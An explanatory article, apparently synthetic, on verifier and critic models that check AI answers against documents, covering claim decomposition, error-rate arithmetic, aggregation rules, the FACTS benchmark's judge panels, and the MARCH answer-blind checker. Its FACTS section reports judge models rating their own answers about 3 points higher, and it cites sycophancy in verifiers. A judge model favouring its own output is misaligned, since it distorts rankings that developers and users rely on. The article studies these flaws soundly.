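# Verifier and critic agents that check AI answers against evidence or captions

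## How a model checks another model's answer

A large language model can write a fluent answer that is wrong. A common safeguard is to have a second model, or a second call to the same model, compare the answer with evidence such as documents, an image, a caption or a database record before anyone relies on it. A model that decides whether to accept an answer is a *verifier*. A *critic* is a verifier that also explains the fault or revises the answer. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches documents and gives them to the answering model.

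Verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, so adding a verifier can raise or lower the number of correct answers a system gives.

The practice grew out of automated fact-checking. FEVER, a standard test set, pairs claims derived from Wikipedia with the sentences that support or refute them, and has a third label for claims without enough evidence. AVeriTeC does the same for real-world claims and web evidence (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 2026). In 2023 FActScore applied the idea to biographies written by language models. It splits a biography into single statements, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each and has a model decide whether the passages support it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) keeps those steps but replaces the splitting prompt, which on general questions often produced statements that no outside source could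 confirm or refute. Other checkers search as they go. FIRE, for example, chooses at each step whether to give a verdict or run another web search. In 2023 *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues) found that FActScore, a checker called FacTool and the search service Perplexity.ai all did poorly at identifying false claims. The best F1 score, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that were actually false, was 0.63 out of 1, from the paper's own GPT-4 method.

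### The checking loop

The full loop has five steps, though many systems skip one or two:

1. A model writes an answer.
2. A model splits the answer into single statements, or claims. This is *claim decomposition*.
3. A search gathers evidence for each claim, unless the user has already supplied it.
4. The verifier compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict.
5. The system accepts the answer, rejects it or sends it back for revision.

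In an invented example, the source passage reads, "The Orrin Point lighthouse opened in 1871. The tower is 34 metres tall." The model answers, "The Orrin Point lighthouse opened in 1871. It is 43 metres tall, and the engineer Ada Lund designed it."

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Orrin Point lighthouse opened in 1871. | Supported | The passage gives the same year. |
| The Orrin Point lighthouse is 43 metres tall. | Contradicted | The passage gives 34 metres. |
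| Ada Lund designed the Orrin Point lighthouse. | Not enough evidence | The passage names no designer. |

A claim has to make sense alone, because the verifier may see it without the sentences around it. This is why the second claim in the table no longer begins with "It". *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also requires the splitting model to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", since dropping one can change the meaning. In that design, the splitting model never sees the evidence, so the evidence can't influence how it words the claims.

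The benefit of decomposition depends on the material. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on SciFact, where one scientific sentence often combines two or three facts, and by 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims are already single facts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when the evidence matches each sub-claim and the verdicts on the sub-claims are reliable, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts are noisy.

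Steps 3 and 4 vary considerably between systems. *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks short political statements. It splits its sources into passages of about 160 words and ranks them by a score weighted 60% on matching words and 40% on similarity of meaning. The verifier then compares the claim with one passage at a time, giving a label, a confidence score and brief reasons for each. The system merges these results into a verdict of true, false or uncertain. Other designs hide the answer from the checker so that the answer's wording cannot influence the verdict. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides the judging between two components. One proposes as many possible errors as it can, and the other checks whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to make the answer fail.

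### Grounded, true and undecided

An answer is *grounded* if the supplied evidence supports it, whether or not it is true. If the passage about the lighthouse contained a misprint and the tower opened in 1874, the claim "opened in 1871" would be grounded but false. The claim that Ada Lund designed the tower is ungrounded, but it may well be true. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) also distinguishes factuality relative to a given document from factuality about the world, and measures only the former.

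A verifier can flag correct answers when its reference values were obtained by a different method. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) checked models' statements against scientific databases. Their simplest check flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity, but 107 of these were correct experimental values. The database held calculated values instead, from a standard method whose results are 1 to 2 electronvolts too low.

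A claim judged "contradicted" needs correcting, while one judged "not enough evidence" may need another search, softer wording or a human reader. Systems that merge the two verdicts make errors when their sources are incomplete. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that models with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though real papers are routinely missing from one database or another.

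A checker can return "not enough information" even when it has the evidence it needs. Pavlíček and Kotyrba's team traced the evidence for 293 claims through a checker built on a small open model. When evidence was easy to find, the checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite true-or-false label. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the program's validation rules overturned. For example, the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

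A verifier can leave most statements undecided. The basic version of TRUST Agents returned "uncertain" for roughly 70% of statements, and a more elaborate version with four reviewers did so for about 82%.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and a verifier sorts them as follows.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right (800)** | Correct acceptance: 720 | False rejection: 80 |
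| **Answer is wrong (200)** | False acceptance: 80 | Correct rejection: 120 |

The *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, here 80 of 800, or 10%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 80 of 200, or 40%.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because a verifier that accepted every answer would be right on 800 of the 1,000, close to the 840 that this verifier sorts correctly. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of right answers accepted (90%) and the share of wrong answers rejected (60%), which is 75% for this verifier. Accepting everything scores 50%, the same as chance. *MiniCheck* (2024) and *Verify with Caution* (2025) both use balanced accuracy to compare systems that check text against documents.

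Papers on verifiers use "false positive" in two opposite senses. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, it means a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. *Verification Mirage* (2026), on medical images, uses it the same way. Polat et al. and Kim et al. use it to mean a correct item that the verifier flags. Both usages are legitimate, because the positive result is "the answer is valid" in the first and "there is an error" in the second. But a "false positive rate of 5%" describes opposite faults in the two cases. Balanced accuracy is the same under both definitions.

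Different checkers make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Both error rates also depend on how the system treats undecided items. The tool that Kim and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark could not decide on about 14% of references. Counting those as accepted gave a false acceptance rate of 18.0% and a false rejection rate of 5.1%. Counting the same references as rejected lowered false acceptance to 1.3% but raised false rejection to 14.0%.

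When errors are rare, most of a verifier's flags can be false alarms, even if its detection and false-alarm rates seem reasonable. GPT-5.1, working without databases, caught 83.7% of the fabricated references in HALLMARK and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. At these rates, if 2% of the references in real submissions are fabricated, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

### When checking helps

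Of the 1,000 answers, the verifier rejects 120 wrong ones and 80 right ones, and the system rewrites all 200. It keeps the other 720 right answers. If half the rewrites are right, they add 100, so the number of right answers rises from 800 to 820.

If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers instead of 10%, it keeps 640 right answers, rewrites 280 answers and recovers 140 of those. The total right falls to 780, which is lower than it would be without the check. The break-even point in this example is a false rejection rate of 15%.

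In general, let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *A* the false acceptance rate and *R* the false rejection rate. Let *g* be the chance that a rewrite fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. Then:

share right after checking = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*)*g* − *pRb*

Checking helps when (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*)*g* is larger than *pRb*. Polat and Kurban's team derived the same identity in terms of errors and tested it on chemical formulas. Models got 22% of formulas wrong, the verifier caught 82% of those errors, and the models corrected 97% of the caught errors once they received the database value. Ignoring any right answers that were broken, these rates predict a remaining error of 4.5%, and the team observed 4%. Across the types of data they tried, models repaired 80–97% of caught errors, while the share of errors caught ranged from 19% to 94%,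 so most of the variation in benefit came from detection.

The formula also explains why a verifier can help a weak model but not a strong one. In *BiVerify* (2026), a method for correcting mathematics answers, the system fixed 261 of 647 wrong answers (40%) and made 22 of 543 correct ones wrong (4%). Accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. If those rates held for a stronger model, the method would stop improving accuracy once about 91% of first answers were correct. Polat and colleagues found a similar pattern with physical constants, where GPT-5.5 got all of them right before checking and 94.3% after, though the change was not statistically significant.

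Without outside evidence, critique can spoil more answers than it corrects. When the same team asked models to critique their own answers for formation energy (a measure of a compound's stability) with no database to consult, the models corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 right ones to wrong.

A system can also withhold rejected answers instead of rewriting them. In the 1,000-answer example, users would then see 800 answers, 90% of them right, and get no answer to the other 200 questions. At the higher false rejection rate, they would see 720 answers, 89% of them right. Withholding therefore raises the share of right answers among those shown, even where rewriting would do harm, but it leaves more questions unanswered.

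### Combining several verdicts

A system with several reviewers needs an *aggregation rule* to turn their verdicts into one. Four are common:

- **Majority:** the answer fails if more than half of the reviewers reject it.
- **Veto:** the answer fails if any reviewer rejects it.
- **Unanimity to reject:** the answer fails only if all reviewers reject it.
- **Averaging:** each reviewer gives a score, and the answer fails if the mean is below a threshold.

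Suppose three reviewers each reject 10% of right answers and miss 40% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Under a veto, a right answer passes only if all three accept it, which has probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, so the false rejection rate is 27.1%. A wrong answer passes only if all three miss it, which has probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. Under a majority rule, the false rejection rate is the probability that two or three reviewers reject a right answer, which is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The last column below applies each rule to the earlier example, in which 800 of 1,000 answers are right at the start and half of the rewrites succeed.

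| Rule | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced accuracy | Right answers after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 40% | 75% | 820 |
| Veto | 27.1% | 6.4% | 83% | 785 |
| Majority | 2.8% | 35.2% | 81% | 854 |
| Unanimity to reject | 0.1% | 78.4% | 61% | 821 |

The veto has the best balanced accuracy but gives the worst final result. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the veto's extra false rejections lose more right answers than its extra catches gain. If only 500 of the 1,000 answers were right at the start, the order would reverse, with 666 right answers under a veto and 655 under a majority.

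Averaging has no entry because its error rates depend on how the scores are distributed. It can also disagree with a majority vote. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, an answer with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 passes a majority vote but fails under averaging because the mean is 0.43.

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently. In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, Gutiérrez (2025) gives the veto formulas for any number of independent reviewers and notes that adding reviewers of the same kind cannot catch an error that none of them can detect. Correlated errors, which several reviewers make on the same items, leave a panel with fewer effective votes than reviewers.

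The direction of the trade-off holds in measured cases. Kim and colleagues applied three of the rules to identical lookups in three bibliographic databases, treating a missing record as a vote to reject. The veto rule, which needs only one vote to reject a reference, wrongly rejected 72.9% of valid references and missed 16.5% of fabricated or altered ones. Requiring a majority to reject wrongly rejected 20.1% and missed 58.3%, while requiring all three votes wrongly rejected 4.9% and missed 74.9%.

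Some rules let a minority of judges reject an answer, which is stricter than a majority vote but more lenient than giving every judge a veto. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges reject raised that to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback, though the team needed human labels to find that four was the best number. About a tenth of the verdicts were in an unusable format, and the majority rule in effect counted these as rejections. After the team repaired most of these verdicts, the majority vote's largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell from 14.8% to 4.8%.

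A majority vote can also override a verdict that only one reviewer reached. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined panels of three judges on claims that some evidence supported and other evidence contradicted. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly chose one side, one judge had reported the conflict but the other two outvoted that judge.

A system faces the same choice of rule when it combines verdicts on separate claims within one answer. *CREDENCE* takes the majority label, so a sentence with two supported parts and one false part passes. The fuller version of TRUST Agents has a model write out the logical structure of the statement, so that "A and B" fails if either part does. This veto rule makes false rejections more common in long answers. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten true claims has an 18% chance of being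 rejected.

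## FACTS: scoring and choosing answers with several judges

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a panel of verifiers, called judges, to score how well other models keep to a document. It combines their verdicts into a percentage and ranks the models by it, so a judge's mistake changes a model's score. It doesn't use the verdicts to correct or block answers. Verdicts like these can also be used to choose among several candidate answers, which AI21 Labs has tried on FACTS Search, a newer benchmark from the same family.

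### Two checks on every answer

The test has 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind's announcement post, *FACTS Grounding* (2024). Each consists of a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. The longest run to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, but *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* gives a mean of 2,500 tokens. The requests call for long answers, such as summaries and comparisons, but do not require creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge. Google DeepMind published 860 examples and kept the other 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

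An eligibility check tests whether the answer addresses the request. Without it, a model could score well with vague answers. In one example from FACTS, the user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. The answer says that wind energy is clean and renewable and has some challenges. The report supports all of this, but the answer is useless.

A grounding check then tests whether the document supports every claim that needs support. If even one of these claims is unsupported, the whole answer counts as inaccurate.

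In the original version of FACTS, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer. For grounding, each judge's score is the percentage of answers it accepts, and the final score is the mean of the three. FACTS doesn't combine the judges' verdicts on an answer into a single verdict, so an answer that two of the three accept adds two-thirds of a point.

The panel disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find it ineligible, and a disqualified answer counts as inaccurate. The designers wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the benchmark focused on grounding.

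The paper's tests of the eligibility judges show why a stricter rule would have been risky. On 450 answers with human labels, Claude wrongly disqualified 16.3% of the eligible answers, Gemini 12.3% and GPT-4o 5.3%. They missed 62.7%, 74.0% and 80.7% of the ineligible ones, respectively. (The paper doesn't name the positive class for these figures, but they make sense only if it is "ineligible", since otherwise the judges would be disqualifying most eligible answers.) If the three judges erred independently, the possible rules would compare as follows.

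| Rule for disqualifying | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge is enough | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| Two of three must agree | 3.3% | 81.8% |
| All three must agree (the FACTS rule) | 0.1% | 98.1% |

Part of this protection holds even if the judges' errors aren't independent. A panel that disqualifies an answer only when all judges agree can't wrongly disqualify more answers than its most lenient judge would alone, so its false rejection rate is at most 5.3%. For the same reason, it misses at least 80.7% of ineligible answers.

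The judges probably did not err independently. Disqualification lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's average score by 2.9 points, from 85.8% to 82.9%, and moved it from first place to second. But at the measured rates, three independent judges would agree to disqualify at most 1.9% of answers, even if every answer were ineligible.

### Choosing the judges against human labels

The designers tested seven wordings of the grounding prompt with each judge on 402 human-labelled answers. They kept the wording with the best macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. The chosen combinations of judge and prompt still made many errors.

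| Judge, with its chosen prompt | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | 45.2% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.2% | 56.5% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 32.3% | 75% |

The false acceptance rates are imprecise because they imply that the sample had only about 62 ungrounded answers. With so few, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

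The prompt that performed best for both Gemini and GPT-4o has the judge label each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. The judge must also quote an excerpt that fully backs each sentence it labels as supported. A simpler prompt asks for one verdict on the whole answer. With that prompt, GPT-4o had a higher plain accuracy (84.7% against 80.5%), but it accepted 94% of the ungrounded answers.

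The choice of macro-F1 also affected which prompt ranked best. Another prompt gave Claude a false acceptance rate of 21.0% and a false rejection rate of 22.4%, for a balanced accuracy of 78%, the highest of any judge and prompt combination. It lost on macro-F1 because most answers in the sample were grounded, so its extra false rejections outnumbered the extra ungrounded answers it caught.

FACTS uses judges from three companies because models tend to favour their own output. In its results, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The effect is hard to see in any single comparison. On the public examples, before disqualification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 87.7% of its own answers and 83.6% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, while both other judges rated Gemini higher. On the private examples, Claude also rated Gemini slightly higher.

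Averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge in three favours a model by 3.23 points, the model's final score rises by about 1.1 points, while a model from a company with no judge on the panel gets no such increase. Judges differ in strictness by much more than this bias. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 70.8% of the public answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, and GPT-4o accepted 50.2% of the same answers.

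### Version 2 and its stricter judges

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced version 2, which kept the same documents and requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three old judges, and the team slightly reworded the grounding prompt. The team chose these two models because they had the best macro-F1 with the new prompt on 320 newly labelled answers. It used two different models, again to limit the bias of any one judge.

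The same trial included the old judges, so the two panels can be compared on identical answers. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report. The old judges used the version 1 prompt, and the new ones used version 2.

| Judge | Version | False rejection | False acceptance | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 1.2% | 85.3% | 56.9 |
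| GPT-4o | 1 | 11.5% | 70.6% | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 21.4% | 72.1% | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 16.7% | 51.5% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 27.4% | 32.4% | 65.2 |

The new panel catches far more ungrounded answers, but it also rejects more grounded ones, 22% on average against 11% for the old panel. Much of GPT-5's strictness comes from the prompt. With the version 1 wording, GPT-5 rejected 7.1% of grounded answers and accepted 72.1% of ungrounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old wording came within half a point of both winners on macro-F1, the selection metric, while rejecting only 7.5% of grounded answers, so a very small difference in that metric determined how often grounded answers are rejected.

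Version 2 uses the same two models to judge eligibility and keeps the general approach of version 1. If both judges must still agree before an answer is disqualified, they protect less against false rejection than three judges would.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently under version 1. Cheng and colleagues report 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro under version 2. The same caution applies to other papers' scores on this test, including the score for MARCH, a checker described in the next section.

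Nor does a model's score reveal how often the judges wrongly rejected its answers. Averaged over the two new judges, false rejection is 22% and false acceptance 42%. If a share *q* of a model's answers is grounded, its expected score before disqualification is:

score = 0.78*q* + 0.42(1 − *q*)

A model that never made an unsupported claim would score 78%, the same score that perfect judges would give a model with 78% of its answers grounded. Distinguishing these two cases requires human labels on the answers.

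The formula can't be used to correct the published scores either, because the error rates change from one set of answers to another. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, well below the 42% that the formula gives a model with no grounded answers. Disqualification could explain a few points of the gap, judging by its effect in version 1. The rest must come from the judges being stricter on o4-mini's answers than on the labelled sample.

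Favouritism may also have affected the top of the version 2 ranking. The three highest scorers are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Two of these are the judges, and the third is closely related to one of them. They may be the best at this task, but a bias of 3.23 points in one of the two judges would add 1.6 points to a model's average score, more than the 0.9-point gap between second and fourth place.

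### The wider suite and its image test

Version 2 is one of four tests in a suite that Google DeepMind launched with Kaggle, a Google-owned platform that runs the evaluations and holds the private questions. The other three are FACTS Parametric, which asks factual questions that a model must answer from memory, FACTS Search, which gives the model a web search tool, and FACTS Multimodal, which asks about images. A model's overall score is its mean accuracy across the four tests.

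The launch ranking for Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) put Gemini 3 Pro first with 68.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1% and GPT-5 with 61.8%. Gemini 3 Pro's lead came from the memory and search tests. On grounding it scored 69.0%, five points lower than its predecessor. The ranking is now a year old and excludes models released since.

The memory test uses a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which grades each answer three times against a reference answer. The test then averages the grades. Cheng and colleagues compared this method with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 and found the same ranking of models. This supports using one judge for short answers with a known solution, but it doesn't rule out errors that the judges share, since these would leave the two rankings alike.

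For the image test, people wrote a list of facts for each of about 1,500 questions and marked some of them as essential. An automated judge then checks each answer for *coverage*, meaning that it includes the essential facts, and *no-contradiction*, meaning that it doesn't contradict the list, common knowledge or the image. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

The two verdicts catch different faults. One question shows a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with "H" and "I" in yellow so that they spell "HI". A model's description passed on coverage because it included all four essential facts, but failed on contradiction because it described the artist's name as white text, when the list of facts had it as black. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on coverage (67.7%) than on no-contradiction (58.8%), while GPT-5 did better on no-contradiction (64.7%) than on coverage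 (59.9%).

Cheng and colleagues checked both verdicts against human annotation. Their figures imply that the coverage judge rejected 35.8% of answers that covered the essential facts and accepted 17.4% of those that did not. The no-contradiction judge rejected 17.7% of answers without contradictions and accepted 21.7% of those with them. An answer has to pass both judges, so if their errors were independent, a faultless answer would pass only 53% of the time. The best accuracy on this test was 46.9%, so judging errors may explain much of why the scores are low. The exact share is unknown because these error rates do not fully carry over to other answers. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 68.4% on coverage, above the 64.2% that a model with perfect coverage would score at these rates.

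### Choosing among candidate answers

A system can also collect several answers to one question and use a verifier to choose between them. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a model answers each problem four times, and the researchers group matching answers into candidates. Majority voting returns the candidate with the most votes. The verifier instead reads the problem and one worked solution per candidate. It doesn't see the vote counts, so it can't simply pick the most common answer. No method can score higher than the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.

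Majority voting fails when most of the models give the same wrong answer. Suppose five models search the web for the height of the Orrin Point lighthouse from the earlier example. Three find a travel site that misprints it as 43 metres, and two find the correct height, 34. The vote returns 43, although all three votes for it come from a single misprint. Adding voters doesn't help. If each model has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong ones all give the same answer, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, even if the models err independently.

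*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measured this split on mathematics problems, with 32 sampled answers to each. On problems where most of the answers were right, voting chose a right answer 99.1% of the time on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 99.7% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school problems. Where most were wrong, voting was right 38.8% of the time on Countdown, against 19.6% for a random pick, because a right answer can still win if the wrong ones are scattered. On GSM8K it was right 19.3% of the time, slightly less than the 21.7% for a random pick. A verifier can therefore make nearly all of its improvement over voting in the second group, and it can do worse than voting in the first. In the first group on GSM8K, the paper's own verifier chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for voting.

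Such gains are plausible in web research, because several models can easily read the same bad page. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, and many require the model to find several facts in turn, such as the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which it must then add together. All models use the same search engine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash marks their answers against a reference answer. A verifier that chooses between candidate answers has no reference answer and must find its own evidence.

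In *You don’t need a frontier model. You need a verifier* (2026), Guy Freund of AI21 Labs reported large gains from this approach. According to Plushcap's summary of the post in *August 2026 Summaries* (2026), adding Claude Opus as a verifier to a fixed pool of models raised accuracy on FACTS Search from 83.3% to 93.4%. With a pool of open-source models, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 80.4%. AI21 Labs then trained a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter verifier on about 6,000 examples balanced between verdicts. It learned to run its own searches, assess each candidate answer and reject unsupported ones. With the stronger pool, it reached 92.9% at a much lower cost than Opus. A fully open-source system reached 77.0% for 1.7 cents per question.

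The evaluation samples had only 100 questions, so the half-point difference between Opus and the small verifier means little. The ten-point gain is more convincing, but its strength depends on how many right answers the verifier made wrong. Correcting ten answers and spoiling none would be strong evidence, while correcting sixteen and spoiling six would give the same gain but could more easily be chance.

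A verifier can wrongly reject many correct answers even when the system scores high on a selection task. If three of five candidates are right and the verifier rejects two of them but accepts the third, the system still returns a right answer and gets full marks. An accuracy of 93.4% therefore shows that the system picked a right answer for 93.4% of questions, and that the pool contained one at least that often. Measuring the false rejection rate requires labeling every candidate and comparing the labels with the verifier's verdicts.

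When AI21 Labs applied its small verifier to BrowseComp-Plus, a different search benchmark, the verifier's recall fell at first, meaning that it rejected more right answers than before. Its precision held up, so the answers it accepted were still usually right. A small amount of extra training on the new material improved recall.

Counting corrected and spoiled answers separately makes a selection method easier to assess. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) did this for five small models running on a laptop. Each model searched for passages, answered and cited its sources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then saw one answer and one cited passage at a time and judged whether the passage supported the answer. A fixed rule started from the most popular answer and used these verdicts to decide whether to switch. The method corrected 91 answers and introduced 12 new mistakes. Claude checked only whether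 the passage supported the answer, so a passage that wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital would count as support for "Sydney".

Questions with several conditions need a more detailed check, because a wrong candidate may satisfy most of them. In the boxer question, a model could identify two of the three men correctly and still get the sum wrong. *FineVerify* (2026) therefore checks candidates against sub-questions instead of giving each a single score. It beat majority voting on four search benchmarks with two models. When a correct candidate was present, *FineVerify* chose it more reliably than methods that score whole candidates.

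### When the retrieved passages conflict

AI21 Labs let its verifier search for more evidence. A verifier limited to a fixed set of passages faces a harder problem when the passages disagree, which is common. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) took unambiguously worded questions, collected up to ten Google results for each and had people compare them. The results gave different answers for about 25% of the questions.

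Rakshit and Flanigan (2025), in *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, tested selection on 813 of these questions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each answered from the passages, and then one of the three acted as verifier and chose the best answer. Measured by exact match with the reference answer, DeepSeek-R1 was the best single model at 56.3%, and a majority vote also scored 56.3%. With Claude 4 as the verifier, accuracy rose to 59.3% after one round of selection and 59.7% after a second.

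This gain is much smaller than the one on FACTS Search. It amounts to 27 more right answers, only eight of them on the 207 questions with conflicting passages. The verifier had little disagreement to work with, since on average 2.6 of the three models gave the majority answer. Some of the gain may also come from wording, because exact match rewards answers phrased like the reference. The prompt told the verifier to keep answers as short as possible and let it write a new one if no candidate was satisfactory. On a more forgiving measure that counts overlapping words, the gain was only 1.5 points, compared with 3.3 on exact match.

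The choice of verifier affected accuracy. When DeepSeek-R1 proposed up to three answers and then chose among them itself, accuracy barely changed, from 56.5% after one round to 56.1% after two. Rakshit and Flanigan conclude that the benefit comes mainly from using different models.

Showing the verifier each candidate's explanation did not reliably help either. In the first round, accuracy with GPT-4o as the verifier was 56.1% with explanations and 58.1% without them. DeepSeek-R1 also did better without them, while Claude 4 did slightly worse. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasonable. When asked where the surname Tavarez comes from, one model answered "the Dominican Republic" and argued that the name is most common there today. The passages support that claim, but the question was about the name's origin.

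## MARCH: a checker that does not see the answer

Unlike the FACTS judges and AI21 Labs' verifier, the checker in *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not see the answer it is judging. It gets only the source documents and questions derived from the answer, and it answers those questions from the documents. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, uses this check to train a small model to keep to its documents. After training, the model answers without the checker.

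### Why hide the answer

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Li and colleagues use the term for a similar fault in verifiers. They argue that a verifier given the question, the documents and the answer together tends to check whether the answer is coherent, and so approves wrong claims that read well.

In the lighthouse example, the passage gives the tower's height as 34 metres and the answer gives 43. A verifier asked whether the passage supports "43 metres" has already seen a plausible figure. If it is asked only how tall the tower is, it has to find the figure in the passage itself, and a program can then compare the two numbers.

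The team cites earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, but doesn't measure this bias in its own checker. None of the team's ablations (runs with one part removed or changed) compares MARCH with an otherwise identical system whose checker sees the answer, so it is unknown how much of MARCH's improvement comes from hiding the answer. In a separate experiment on medical images, hiding the answer did not help.

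### From an answer to a list of numbers

One model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, plays three roles under three different prompts:

1. The **Solver** reads the user's question and the retrieved documents and writes an answer.
2. The **Proposer** reads the answer and writes a question for every important number in it. It pairs each question with the number from the answer.
3. The **Checker** receives the questions and the documents, but not the answer or the paired numbers. For each question, it states its evidence and gives a number, or replies "Cannot answer".

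For the lighthouse answer, the result would look like this.

| Proposer's question | Number in the answer | Checker's number | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Orrin Point lighthouse open? | 1871 | 1871 | Yes |
| How many metres tall is the Orrin Point lighthouse? | 43 | 34 | No |

The answer fails because the second pair doesn't match. The claim that Ada Lund designed the lighthouse produces no question because it contains no number. If the Solver had written 34 metres, the answer would have passed with this unsupported claim still in it. Li and colleagues focus on numbers because models often misquote figures when they work from data-heavy documents.

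Each question must contain enough context for the Checker to find the right figure, and this context can reveal part of the answer. The paper's appendix includes a real case about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. The Solver wrote seven points, the Proposer drew five questions from them, and the Checker's answers matched all five numbers. In two of the questions, the Proposer asked for the lower and upper ends of the range of patients who have hallucinations, 52% and 59%. According to the evidence that the Checker cited, 52% applies to one group of patients and 59% to another. The Solver had combined two findings into one range, the Proposer had based its questions on that range, and the Checker supplied the two ends. The points about drug resistance, brain scans and a suspect fruit contained no numbers, so the Checker never examined them.

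### The all-or-nothing reward

The comparison determines the reward that the model receives in training. Let *aᵢ* be the number in the answer for question *i*, and *âᵢ* the Checker's number. Then:

- reward = 0 if *aᵢ* = *âᵢ* for every question
- reward = −1 otherwise

An answer with one mismatch therefore receives the same penalty as an answer with ten. The team reasons that a single false claim makes the whole answer unreliable, which is also how FACTS treats grounding.

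Under this rule, one mistake by the Checker is enough to penalise a correct answer. Suppose the Solver correctly writes that the lighthouse opened in 1871 and is 34 metres tall. The Checker finds the year but overlooks the height and replies "Cannot answer". The reward is −1, the same as for an answer with both figures wrong.

When one failed claim is enough to penalise a whole answer, longer answers are more likely to be penalised wrongly. If the Checker gets each number wrong 5% of the time, independently, the chance of penalising a correct answer is 10% with two numbers, 23% with five and 40% with ten.

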